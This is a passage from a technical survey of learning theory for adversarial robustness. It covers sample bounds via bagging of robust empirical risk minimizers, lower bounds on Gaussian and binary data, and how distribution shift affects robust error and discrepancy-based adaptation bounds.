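4. It thins out the vote until a limited number of training examples determine the whole classifier. A classifier that depends on few examples and is robustly correct on all the others is unlikely to have a large robust error.

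The last step makes the sample bound depend on the *dual VC dimension* d\*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every pattern of 0s and 1s is the set's output on some input. The thinned vote has on the order of d\* members, each determined by on the order of d examples, so the sample bound is of order d·d\*/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

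For half-spaces, d\* is about the same as d. In general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 10, the bound can therefore contain a factor of 10 × 2,047 = 20,470, compared with 10 in the bound for ordinary learning. Nobody had shown that any learner needs so many examples. The 2019 paper leaves open whether a linear dependence on d is possible and recommends looking at bagging and other ensemble methods as alternatives to RERM.

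### Bagging brings the bound down to linear

Bagging (bootstrap aggregating), a method from the 1990s, trains the same learner on many random resamples of the data and combines the results by a vote. Montasser applies it to RERM. The learner repeatedly picks a random initial stretch of the training data, between a quarter of the sample and nearly all of it, draws a resample of the same length from that stretch with replacement, and runs RERM on the resample. In the realizable setting with m examples, the majority vote of the resulting predictors has robust error of order (d + log(1/δ))/m, so the required sample size no longer includes the factor d\*.

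A vote succeeds where a single RERM fails because the adversary must find one perturbation z that at least half of the classifiers get wrong. Against a single RERM, it only needs a perturbation that this one classifier gets wrong, and in the construction above there is often one within reach. Montasser considers the RERMs that result from all possible training samples and, for each example, the perturbation that the largest share of them misclassify. The probability that this share reaches θ is at most of order d/(θ²m). Nearly all of the RERMs may misclassify some point close to a given input, but these points mostly differ from one RERM to another.

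Hanneke and Shaeiri reach the same rate with a different method, which they call *binomial bagging*. Their learner runs RERM on all 2^m subsets of the m training examples and takes the majority vote. Equivalently, it predicts the label that RERM is more likely to output when each example is kept independently with probability 1/2.

#### At most 60d examples can go wrong

Take a sample of m examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. Leave out one example, apply binomial bagging to the other m − 1, and check whether the resulting vote misclassifies any perturbation of the example left out. Do this for each example, and let q be the number of examples on which the vote fails. For each of these q examples, choose one misclassified perturbation and call it the example's *witness*. The claim is that q is at most 60d, however large m is.

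1. Consider one of the q failures. Half of the 2^m subsets of the sample omit this example, and the RERMs trained on those subsets are the voters. Since the vote is wrong at the witness, at least half of the voters are wrong there. So at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that errs at this witness.
2. Averaged over all subsets, a RERM therefore errs on at least q/4 of the q witnesses. No classifier errs on more than q of them, so the average can be this high only if at least 1/16 of the subsets produce classifiers that err on q/5 witnesses or more.
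3. A class of VC dimension d can't produce many different patterns of errors. By a standard result, Sauer's lemma, there are at most (eq/d)^d patterns on q points when q is at least d. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m / (16(eq/d)^d) subsets.
4. A RERM trained on a subset that includes an example is correct on all perturbations of that example, including the witness. Every subset that produces the pattern in step 3 must therefore omit all the examples whose witnesses the pattern gets wrong. There are at least q/5 of these, so at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets can produce the pattern.
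5. Comparing steps 3 and 4 gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d. The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality already fails. The same happens for every d once q reaches 60d.

Each left-out example is a fresh test case for a vote trained on the others, so the expected robust error of binomial bagging with m − 1 training examples is at most 60d/m. For d = 10 and m = 60,000, the bound is 1%.

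This argument doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation sets, because it uses only one witness from each set, whether the adversary chose it from two alternatives or infinitely many. Earlier bounds for adversaries with at most k options per input grew with log k, and Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro show that proper learners sometimes can't avoid such a factor.

The counting argument bounds the average error over random samples. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply binomial bagging to many prefixes of the sample and take a majority vote over the resulting votes. This adds a log(1/δ)/m term to the error bound.

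#### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic setting, step 4 fails because a RERM can err on examples in its own training subset. Hanneke and Shaeiri replace that step with two comparisons. First, a subset's RERM makes no more robust errors on the retained examples than the best classifier for the full sample makes on them. Second, the gap between the RERM's errors on omitted and on retained examples is a correlation with random coin flips, which is small for any class of low VC dimension. A fixed majority rule would discard how close each vote was, so the learner keeps the share of voters that output 1 and uses held-out examples to choose the cutoff above which it outputs 1.

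If R\* is the lowest robust error in the class, the learner's robust error is at most

R\* + C·( √(R\*·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m ),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the class, the distribution or the perturbation map. Reaching robust error R\* + ε therefore takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples at most, and fewer if R\* is small. Suppose that (d + log(1/δ))/m is 0.001. Apart from the constant, the excess over R\* is then 0.1 percentage points if R\* is 0 and 1.1 points if R\* is 10%. These rates match those of ordinary learning. Montasser also covers the agnostic setting, but with an extra factor of log² m multiplying d under the square root.

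The rates are optimal for a learner that must cope with every perturbation map. For a particular map, robust learning can be easier than ordinary learning. The class of all classifiers on an infinite domain has infinite VC dimension, so it is not learnable in the ordinary sense. But if the adversary can replace any input with any other, only the two constant classifiers can be robust, and in the realizable setting a single example shows which of them to choose. It is still an open question what determines how many examples are needed for a given class and perturbation map.

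### The vote may need exponentially many members

The dual VC dimension, no longer a factor in the number of examples, still affects the number of classifiers to train. Binomial bagging in its exact form needs 2^m RERMs, but a random selection of subsets approximates the vote well. Montasser shows that on the order of d\* + log(1/δ) calls to RERM are enough for his version. The learner of 2019 needed on the order of m^d calls, about a billion for a class of VC dimension 3 and a sample of 1,000. It then had to run its boosting rounds one after another, because each round depends on the results of the earlier ones. Bagging has no such rounds, and all its calls can run in parallel. (A single call can itself be infeasible, which is a separate problem.)

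The dependence on d\* is unavoidable for learners that can access the class only through RERM. Such a learner can submit any set of examples and use the returned classifiers in any way. For every d, Montasser constructs classes of VC dimension d with d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1. Any such learner that makes at most d\* − 1 calls has a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on at least one of these classes, however many examples it has. When d = 10, even 2,046 calls are not enough.

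The case d = 1, where d\* is 3, shows the idea. Every perturbed input has a correct label, which at most one classifier in a very large class gets wrong. Suppose two calls have returned classifiers f and g. There is an input with correct label 1 that only f gets wrong, and another with correct label 0 that only g gets wrong. On both, f outputs 0 and g outputs 1, so the learner cannot tell the two inputs apart, though they need opposite labels. With a third classifier, the learner could take a majority vote, which would be correct because at most one of the three can be wrong on any input.

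For larger d, up to 2^d − 1 classifiers can be wrong on the same input. A set of 2^(d+1) − 2 returned classifiers can then split into two equal groups, either of which might be wrong, and adding one more classifier rules out such a tie. The rest of the proof closes two loopholes. It uses a class so large that the calls are unlikely to return the one classifier with zero robust error, and it divides the inputs into many blocks with randomly scrambled names, so that what the learner learns about one block doesn't carry over to the next.

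In ordinary learning, by contrast, a majority vote of three classifiers achieves the optimal rate whatever the VC dimension, according to results Montasser cites. Robustness can therefore require exponentially more classifiers even though it requires no more examples. For half-spaces the number of classifiers is modest, because d\* is about d. The lower bound does not cover learners that can inspect the class directly.

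### Gaussian data, where robustness does cost more

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) seems to contradict the 2026 rates. It describes a distribution on which one example is enough for high clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows with the input dimension.

Each input has N coordinates. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is y·θ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is an unknown vector whose coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, proportional to N^(1/4), so when N is large, the noise is much larger than the signal in any single coordinate. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to ρ.

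A learner with one example (x, y) can use the vector w = y·x and classify a new input x′ by the sign of w·x′. The signal adds up over the coordinates to about N, while the noise terms partly cancel and their sum is of order σ²√N. If σ is a small enough multiple of N^(1/4), the noise is a small fraction of N and the clean error is at most 1%.

The adversary avoids this cancellation by moving every coordinate of x′ by ρ in the direction that favors the wrong label. This changes w·x′ by ρ times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. Since w is mostly noise, that sum is of order σN, and the attack succeeds once ρσ is well above 1. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in w by a factor of √n, so the learner needs n of order ρ²σ² = ρ²√N.

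Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other learner does much better. With fewer than about ρ²√N / log N examples, every learner has an expected robust error of almost 1/2, the same as a classifier that always outputs one label. The proof treats θ as random. Given the sample, the learner's best prediction is that new inputs with label 1 are centred on some vector v and those with label −1 on −v. When examples are few, every coordinate of v is likely to be smaller than ρ, so the adversary can subtract v from every input with label 1 and add it to every input with label −1. Under this prediction, both classes then have the same distribution, and any classifier is wrong half of the time.

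This gap is consistent with the 2026 rates, which compare robust and ordinary learning on the worst distribution for each. Linear classifiers on N coordinates have a VC dimension of about N, so a guarantee for all distributions needs a number of examples proportional to N even without an adversary. On the Gaussian data, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √N. For N = 10,000, ignoring constants and the factor ρ², that is 1 and 100 examples, compared with 10,000 in the worst case. Robustness makes this unusually easy problem harder, but the number of examples needed stays within the distribution-free bound.

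The size of the gap also depends on the data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues study a second distribution in which every coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with the class only slightly more often than not. One example again gives low clean error. Linear classifiers need many more to be robust, but one example is enough for a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to 1 or −1, whichever is nearer, because rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1.

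| Data and classifier | Examples for low clean error | Examples for low robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, any classifier | 1 | at least about ρ²√N / log N; about ρ²√N are enough |
| Binary, linear classifier | 1 | at least about ρ²N / log N, for ρ up to order N^(−1/4) |
| Binary, rounding before a linear classifier | 1 | 1, for any ρ below 1 |

The Gaussian lower bound is directly connected to distribution shift because the damaging perturbation is the same for all inputs of a class and depends on the training sample but not on the classifier. A target distribution in which the two classes have moved toward each other would do the same damage without an adversary. However, the bound applies only to the number of labelled examples, and its proof does not cover learners that also see unlabelled target inputs, as they do in the joint task.

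Experiments with neural networks show a similar pattern. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, until it fit nearly all the training images even under attack. Its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. On the MNIST digits, the same method reached about 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images. MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a rounding layer to the network considerably reduced the number of images it needed. The same layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

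Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small for robust training. Another possible explanation is the failure of proper learners, since adversarial training approximates RERM and outputs a single network. The experiments vary the amount of data but not the kind of learner, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations. The theorems don't settle the question either. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro leave open whether any neural network class of practical interest has a gap between proper and improper learning, and Hanneke and Shaeiri list as an open question whether a vote of adversarially trained networks would generalize better than a single one.

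### One flipped bit, under another definition

The one-bit impossibility theorem of Gourdeau and colleagues is also consistent with the 2026 rates, because it concerns robust error measured against each altered input's own true label. Gourdeau and colleagues call this *exact-in-the-ball* error, and call the robust error in the results above *constant-in-the-ball* error. When the adversary may flip one bit of an n-bit string, the theorem rules out learning any non-trivial class on all distributions from a number of examples polynomial in n, even for an improper learner with unlimited computing time.

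A class is trivial in the theorem's sense if it consists of one rule, or of two rules that disagree on every input. In either case, one example is enough to identify the true rule. Every other class contains two rules f and g that agree on some inputs and disagree on others. The proof, slightly simplified, is as follows.

1. Start at an input where f and g agree and flip one bit at a time until reaching an input where they disagree. Somewhere on the way, a single flip leads from an input z on which they agree to an input z′ on which they don't.
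2. Let the distribution produce strings close to z. Each bit independently equals the corresponding bit of z with probability 1 − η, where η is tiny.
3. Suppose that n is 100, η is 10⁻¹² and the learner has a billion examples. The chance that any bit in any example differs from z is at most 10%. Otherwise the sample consists of a billion copies of z, all with the same label, whether the true rule is f or g.
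4. Whatever classifier the learner outputs, it disagrees with f or with g at z′. The adversary can turn z into z′, and nearly every test input is z. The classifier's exact-in-the-ball errors against f and against g therefore add up to almost 1.
5. If a coin flip decides which of the two rules is the true one, the learner's expected error is at least about 0.9 × 1/2, or 45%.

Gourdeau and colleagues let η shrink faster than any polynomial in 1/n to rule out every polynomial sample size. Their construction gives every string nonzero probability, so a large enough sample would reveal the label of z′. Putting all the probability on z would shorten the proof, but then z′ would never occur.

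The same example is easy under constant-in-the-ball error. The learner needs only one copy of z and outputs its label everywhere. The robust error of this classifier is almost 0, because nearly every test input is z and flipping a bit doesn't change the output. The classifier may well be wrong about the true label of z′, but that label doesn't affect the constant-in-the-ball error at z. Exactly one of f and g gives z and z′ different labels. If that one is the true rule, its constant-in-the-ball error is almost 1, even though it labels every string correctly.

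Under constant-in-the-ball error, an example's label is also the required output at every allowed perturbation of that example. Step 4 of the binomial bagging proof needs this property to conclude that a RERM that has seen an example is correct at its witness. Exact-in-the-ball error instead requires the true label at each perturbed point, which the example does not reveal and no method of resampling or voting can supply. If perturbations are too small to change the true label, both definitions require the same outputs, and the theorem's hard cases do not arise.

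Exact-in-the-ball learning becomes possible for some classes under assumptions about the distribution. Gourdeau and colleagues study monotone conjunctions, rules that output 1 if and only if every bit in some fixed set is 1, with all strings equally likely. The outcome depends on how the number of flips compares with log n. For example, two rules might each require 40 bits, with none in common. A random string satisfies each rule with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so in a sample of a million strings, both rules almost certainly label every string 0. But in at least half of all strings, 20 or more of the 40 bits that the second rule requires are already 1. An adversary with 20 flips can set the rest to 1, making the second rule output 1 while the first almost always still outputs 0. The learner can't tell which rule is true, so its expected error is at least about one quarter.

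If the adversary can flip only on the order of log n bits, a polynomial number of examples is enough. When a rule requires few bits, the learner sees enough examples with label 1 to identify it exactly. A rule that requires many bits outputs 1 so rarely that the adversary can seldom reach a string with label 1, so being wrong about those strings adds little to the learner's error.

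## How a shift in the inputs changes the best achievable robust error

A learner with unlimited labelled target data still fails if no classifier is robust on the target. A shift can cause this without making the clean problem harder. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, start from the fact that a classifier can undo any invertible change to its inputs, so such a change leaves the lowest possible clean error the same. It can still raise the lowest possible robust error by bringing inputs with different labels close together.

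### An invertible map that destroys robustness

Let inputs be uniform in the cube [0, 1]^n, and let the label be 1 if the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε. A classifier that uses the labeling rule makes no errors on clean inputs, and the adversary can fool it only when the first coordinate is within ε of 1/2. Its robust error is therefore 2ε, the lowest possible.

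An invertible map can send the inputs with label 1 to the points whose coordinates sum to more than n/2, and the other inputs to the remaining points. Both halves of the cube have volume 1/2, so the map can keep the distribution uniform. The ideal classifier now compares the sum with n/2 and still makes no clean errors. Its robust error follows from Chebyshev's inequality.

1. Each coordinate has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so the sum has mean n/2 and variance n/12.
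2. By moving all coordinates in the same direction, the adversary can change the sum by nε. The attack fails only if the sum is at least nε away from n/2.
3. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most the variance divided by the squared distance, (n/12)/(nε)² = 1/(12nε²).

The robust error is therefore at least 1 − 1/(12nε²). Ding and colleagues get the weaker bound 1 − 1/(4nε²) because they use a variance of 1/4 per coordinate, the largest possible for a variable between 0 and 1.

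A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 coordinates, and a common choice of ε is 8/255. With these values, the ideal classifier's robust error is about 0.06 before the map and at least 0.91 after it by the weaker bound, or 0.97 by the stronger one. The actual error after the map is higher still, because the sum has a standard deviation of 16 and the adversary can shift it by 96, so the attack fails on only a few inputs in a billion.

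These figures are for the perfectly accurate classifier, which is not the most robust one. A classifier that always outputs 0 has a robust error of 1/2 on the same data, so the best achievable robust error is at most 1/2. A reflection argument shows that it isn't much lower. Replacing each coordinate by the standard normal value with the same percentile turns the input into a Gaussian vector. Reflecting this vector so that the sum of its entries changes sign, then converting back, gives the input's mirror image. This reflection preserves the uniform distribution, almost never changes a coordinate by more than 2ε, and changes the label of about 86% of inputs. The adversary can move an input and its mirror image to the point halfway between them, so any classifier is wrong about at least one input in each pair with different labels, and its robust error is at least about 43%. The map has therefore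 raised the best achievable robust error from 6% to between 43% and 50%.

The example depends on the coordinates being spread over the whole interval. If every coordinate were 0 or 1, rounding would undo the perturbation, as on the binary data of Schmidt and colleagues, and the robust error would be 0. The example is also not covariate shift, because the inputs are uniform before and after the map but almost half of them change label. It would become covariate shift if we added a coordinate that marks the domain, with two values too far apart for the adversary to turn one into the other, because a single labelling rule would then cover both domains. The robust errors would not change.

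### Concentration of measure and its limits

The sum rule is vulnerable because almost all points of a high-dimensional cube lie close to the rule's decision boundary. More generally, in many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all points lie close to any set that has probability at least one half. This property is called *concentration of measure*. Ding and colleagues use a version for the uniform distribution on the cube. If a set has probability a, a random point lies within Euclidean distance r of it with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + r√(2π)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

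Suppose that ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube and that a classifier labels every clean input correctly. For any one class, the other nine fill 90% of the cube. With r = 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1.28 + 1.25), so at least 99.4% of all points lie within 0.5 of one of those nine. Even if the remaining 0.6% all belonged to the one class, they would make up only about 6% of its inputs, so the adversary can fool the classifier on at least 94% of inputs. In 3,072 dimensions, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes a typical coordinate by 0.009, or about 2 of the 255 brightness levels.

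A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues extends this kind of limit to inaccurate classifiers. In the form given by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, it covers any class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube. An input from that class is misclassified or open to attack with probability at least

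1 − U·e^(−πr²)/(2πr),

where U is the highest density of the class. With ten equal classes, U is 10, and for r = 1 the bound is 93%. At most one class can occupy more than half of the cube, so every classifier has a robust error of at least about 84%.

Real images are not uniform in a cube. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such theorems as a warning about geometry that does not rule out robustness on real images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption by drawing a box around each class in three image collections and writing its volume as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. Such a small volume makes the density U enormous, and the bound is uninformative unless the mean squared change per pixel exceeds roughly λ/π. For λ = 0.80 this is 0.25, enough to turn any image plain grey, whereas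 the attacks typically needed between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The boxes may be too small, because each seed class had only 300 original images, supplemented with flipped, rotated and otherwise altered copies. But the estimate would have to be wrong by orders of magnitude for the bound to be useful.

The networks were not robust even without this obstacle. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues scaled the same images down to different sizes, then trained and attacked separate networks at each size. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seed images, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of inputs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 × 64 pixels to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 × 400. The researchers leave open whether the data, the geometry or the network architecture is responsible.

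### Digits and photographs with altered pixels

Ding and colleagues tested for the same sensitivity on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They made the digits less black and white by blurring their edges, and pushed the photographs' pixels toward 0 or 1, which they call saturation. People can still recognize most of the altered images. For each variant, they trained one network normally and another adversarially, then tested both on that variant, so the results don't measure how well a fixed network transfers. The adversary could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on the digits and 8/255 on the photographs.

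| Images | Clean accuracy, normal training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, strongest blur | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, less saturated (level 1) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original (level 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
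| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rounded to 0 or 1 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between saturation levels 1 and 16, clean accuracy under normal training varies by about 2 percentage points and robust accuracy by 46. The saturation formula explains much of this. Level p raises the distance |2x − 1| of a pixel x from mid-grey to the power 2/p. Original pixels have one of 256 values, and at level 16 even those closest to mid-grey end up near 0.25 or 0.75. A change of 8/255 can't move any pixel across the middle, so the adversary can't alter the image produced by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. A network can still use finer differences in brightness, which help clean accuracy, but the adversary can disturb those. Robust accuracy at level 16 is almost the same as on rounded images, which suggests that the robust network relies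 mainly on the information that survives rounding.

These 2019 results used the networks and attacks of that time, and they show what adversarial training achieved rather than what is achievable. The evidence for the rounded digits is firmer. Ding and colleagues used a training method that proved an upper limit on the network's robust error on the test set. That limit was 3.0% for the rounded digits and 37.7% for the original digits.

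The distance between classes doesn't fully explain the differences in robustness. Ding and colleagues moved the pixel values of the original and rounded digits toward mid-grey until their classes were as close together as those of a blurred version. An adversary could then change about 9% of the network's answers on the blurred digits, 5% on the adjusted originals and 1% on the adjusted rounded digits. A task that is harder on clean inputs also isn't always harder to make robust. Reducing photographs of clothing to their outlines lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 88.3% but raised robust accuracy from 65.3% to 86.6%.

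### What limits the change

A classifier's robust error is the probability of drawing a labelled input that the adversary can turn into an error. For a fixed classifier and perturbation map, the set of such inputs is the same under source and target. The classifier's robust error therefore differs between the two by at most the total variation distance between their labelled distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any one set. This bound holds for every classifier, so it also limits the difference between the best achievable robust errors.

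In the cube example, the two labelling rules disagree on about 49% of inputs, and the total variation distance is 0.49. The best robust error before the map was 6%, so the bound allows up to about 55% afterwards, not far above the actual value. The ideal classifier's robust error rises from 6% to almost 100%, but this doesn't violate the bound because the ideal classifier after the map is different from the one before.

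Total variation does not measure how far inputs move. If every input moves slightly, to a point where the source has no inputs, total variation is 1 and the bound is useless. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound that accounts for how far inputs move. A classifier's *average robustness* is the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently from the input's true label. The *conditional Wasserstein distance* between source and target is the smallest average distance the source inputs must move to match the target inputs, with each label handled separately. If both domains have the same label frequencies, average robustness changes by at most this distance.

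1. Pair each target input with a source input of the same label, in the way that makes the average distance within pairs as small as possible.
2. Take the point nearest to the source input that the classifier gets wrong. Since the labels match, it is also an error for the target input.
3. By the triangle inequality, the target input is at most as far from this error as the source input is, plus the distance between the two inputs.
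4. Averaging over all pairs shows that average robustness on the target exceeds that on the source by at most the conditional Wasserstein distance. Swapping the roles of source and target gives the other direction.

Equal label frequencies are necessary because the mix of labels affects the average distance from an input to the classifier's nearest error. Suppose this distance averages 1 unit for inputs with label 0 and 3 units for inputs with label 1. Changing the mix of labels from 50:50 to 90:10 lowers the overall average from 2 to 1.2, even though the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

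The bound is also tight. For any classifier, we can construct a target distribution by moving every source input a fraction α of the way toward its nearest error and keeping its label. Each input is then closer to that error by exactly the distance it moved, so average robustness falls by the full conditional Wasserstein distance. This target is tailored to one classifier, but Sehwag and colleagues leave open whether some training algorithm produces classifiers that lose much less robustness on average.

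#### From average distance to robust error

Average robustness is a poor substitute for robust error at a fixed reach. If half of the inputs lie on errors and the other half are 2 units from the nearest error, the average is 1, the same as if every input were 1 unit from an error. An adversary with a reach of 0.5 causes a robust error of 50% in the first case and 0% in the second. The best average robustness isn't a sensible benchmark either. A classifier that always outputs 0 is never wrong about an input with label 0, so its average distance to an error is infinite.

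The pairing argument also gives a bound on robust error itself. Let R(ε) be a classifier's robust error against an adversary with reach ε. Pair source and target inputs in any way, and let m(s) be the share of pairs that are more than s apart or have different labels. Then

R(ε) on the target ≤ R(ε + s) on the source + m(s).

If a paired source and target input are at most s apart, any error within ε of the target input is within ε + s of the source input. Setting s = 0 gives the total variation bound. If no pair is more than s apart, m(s) is 0, and the shift adds s to the adversary's perturbation radius. If only the conditional Wasserstein distance w is known, m(s) is at most w/s for the best pairing.

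The report's first worked example, with inputs on a line and an adversary who can move each input by up to 0.12, shows how much this can help. The classes are 0.4 apart on the source, so the threshold 0.5 has zero robust error there even if the adversary can move inputs by up to 0.2. Subtracting 0.12 from 0.2 leaves s = 0.08. Only the target inputs between 0.38 and 0.40 and between 0.60 and 0.62 are more than 0.08 from the source. If the rest of the target has the same shape as the source, all other inputs can be paired within that distance. The two intervals hold 4% of the target, so the bound is 4%, compared with 20% for the total variation bound, and 4% is also the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve.

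### When source and target barely overlap

Robustness can transfer between distributions that are far apart in total variation. Sehwag and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers on a million images from each of seven generative models and tested them on real CIFAR-10 images. They also trained networks to distinguish synthetic images from real ones. Even for DDPM, the best of the generators, such a network was right 98.3% of the time. On a balanced test, this accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.97, so the bound based on that distance guarantees practically nothing. Yet the classifier trained on DDPM images had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on real images, compared with 48.7% for one trained on the 50,000 real training images.

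The conditional Wasserstein distance is difficult to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues estimate closeness by testing how well a network can distinguish images from the two distributions after an adversary has perturbed them. If small perturbations are enough to make the network fail, the distributions are close. Their measure, ARC, is the area between the 50% line and the network's accuracy, plotted against perturbation size.

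| Generator | Accuracy at telling its images from real ones | ARC | Robust accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 98.3% | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 99.9% | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 99.9% | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 99.9% | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffBigGAN | 99.9% | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC ranked all seven generators correctly, while FID, the usual measure of image quality, was off by 1.7 places on average. The theorem does not quite predict this result, because it compares one classifier on two distributions, while the experiment trains a new classifier for each generator. With perfect discriminators, the conditional Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC, so a large ARC proves that two distributions are far apart, but a small one does not prove that they are close.

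### Shifts that move some inputs farther than others

A shift that moves inputs only a small distance on average can still greatly increase a classifier's error if it moves only the inputs that are easiest to misclassify. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) compute the highest error a given classifier can have on any distribution within a set distance of the test data. The limit can apply to the average distance moved (p = 1), to the root mean square distance (p = 2), or to each input separately (p = ∞), and this last case gives ordinary robust error.

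For p = 1, the best strategy is to move the inputs with the nearest errors first and stop when the average distance reaches the limit. If every input is 2ε from an error, an adversary who can move each input by at most ε can't cause any errors, but a shift with an average distance of ε can cause errors on half of the inputs by moving them 2ε. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, Le and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 84.6% to 55.5% for p = ∞, 25.2% for p = 2 and 12.9% for p = 1. The true minimum may be lower still, since the search can miss nearby errors. Robust accuracy against moves of up to ε therefore doesn't guarantee the same accuracy under shifts with an average distance of ε, although natural shifts aren't chosen to target a particular classifier's weak points.

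Randomizing the classifier gives a guarantee that depends only on the average distance the inputs move. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds random noise to each input before classifying it. The noisy versions of two nearby inputs have almost the same distribution, so the classifier's expected accuracy can't change abruptly between them. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, accuracy changes by at most 2Φ(w/(2σ)) − 1 when the inputs move an average Euclidean distance of w. For w = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this bound is about 8 percentage points. The guarantee covers clean accuracy on the shifted data, and the noise may lower accuracy in both domains.

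Bounds for other losses don't necessarily apply to robust error. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), Le and colleagues study training against every distribution within some Wasserstein distance of the source. When the target lies in the worst direction, a larger radius brings this set of distributions closer to including it. But they prove that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, can rank classifiers in the wrong order at every radius. With two classes, a classifier that is barely right on every input has a loss of about 0.69 per input. One that is barely wrong on 90% of inputs and confidently right on the other 10% has a loss of about 0.62. If the adversary can't change either classifier's answers, minimizing this loss selects the second, with a robust error of 90%, over the first, which has no robust errors.

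## Bounds on how far robustness carries from source to target

The distance bounds on lost robustness compare labelled distributions, but a learner in the joint task has no target labels. The classical bound on clean target error partly avoids this problem, because the learner can estimate the discrepancy without target labels. Deng and colleagues extended that bound to robust error in 2023. Their extension is sound, but their theorems do not establish their further claim that robust adaptation is "provably harder" than clean adaptation. Huang and colleagues present their 2025 bound as the first for this task, but the 2023 bound preceded it.

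### The classical bound with an adversary

Two classifiers h and h′ *disagree under attack* on an input x if h(z) ≠ h′(z) for some perturbation z in U(x), with the same z given to both. The *adversarial discrepancy* is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between their rates of disagreement under attack on the source and on the target.

Let h_S and h_T be the classifiers in the class with the lowest robust error on the source and on the target. Every h in the class then satisfies

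robust target error of h ≤ robust source error of h + adversarial discrepancy + J,

where the joint term J is the robust source error of h_S, plus the robust target error of h_T, plus how often h_S and h_T disagree under attack on the target. The proof follows that of the classical bound, but applies the triangle inequality at the perturbed point. If h errs at a perturbation z of a target input, then h_T errs at z, or h_T and h_S disagree there, or h_S and h disagree there. The first two cases are terms of J, and the adversarial discrepancy carries the third over to the source.

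In the first worked example, where the adversary can move inputs by 0.05, the thresholds 0.35 and 0.65 disagree under attack on the 20% of target inputs in the two bands and on no source input. The adversarial discrepancy is 20%, the same as the clean discrepancy. The threshold 0.5 has no robust errors in either domain, so J is 0. For a threshold with no robust source errors, the bound on robust target error is 20%, and the true worst case is 10%. If the adversary can move inputs by 0.12, the discrepancy stays at 20% but J rises to 4%, the robust error that no classifier can avoid on the target.

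A stronger adversary can even make the discrepancy smaller. With a reach of 1, it can move any input to a point between any two thresholds, so every pair disagrees on every input in both domains. The adversarial discrepancy is then 0, but every threshold has a robust error of 1, and J is at least 2. A small adversarial discrepancy therefore indicates that robustness will transfer only if J is also small, and J depends on target labels. *DART* (2024) derives a similar bound, with both terms evaluated on a worst-case target, and has the same limitation.

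### The cost of estimating the discrepancy

A learner sees samples, not distributions, and must estimate the discrepancy from them. The error of this estimate depends on how flexible the class is, which Deng and colleagues measure by Rademacher complexity. For a class F of functions and a sample x₁, …, x_m, the *Rademacher complexity* is

E[ max over f in F of (1/m) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. It measures how well some function in the class can match random signs. A class with one function has complexity 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of 1s and −1s on the sample has complexity 1.

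For adaptation, the relevant functions are not single classifiers but losses between pairs of them, x ↦ ℓ(h(x), h′(x)), because the discrepancy compares pairs. The adversarial version replaces this loss with its largest value over the perturbations of x. Neither version involves labels. If the loss is at most M, then with high probability the sample discrepancy differs from the true one by at most

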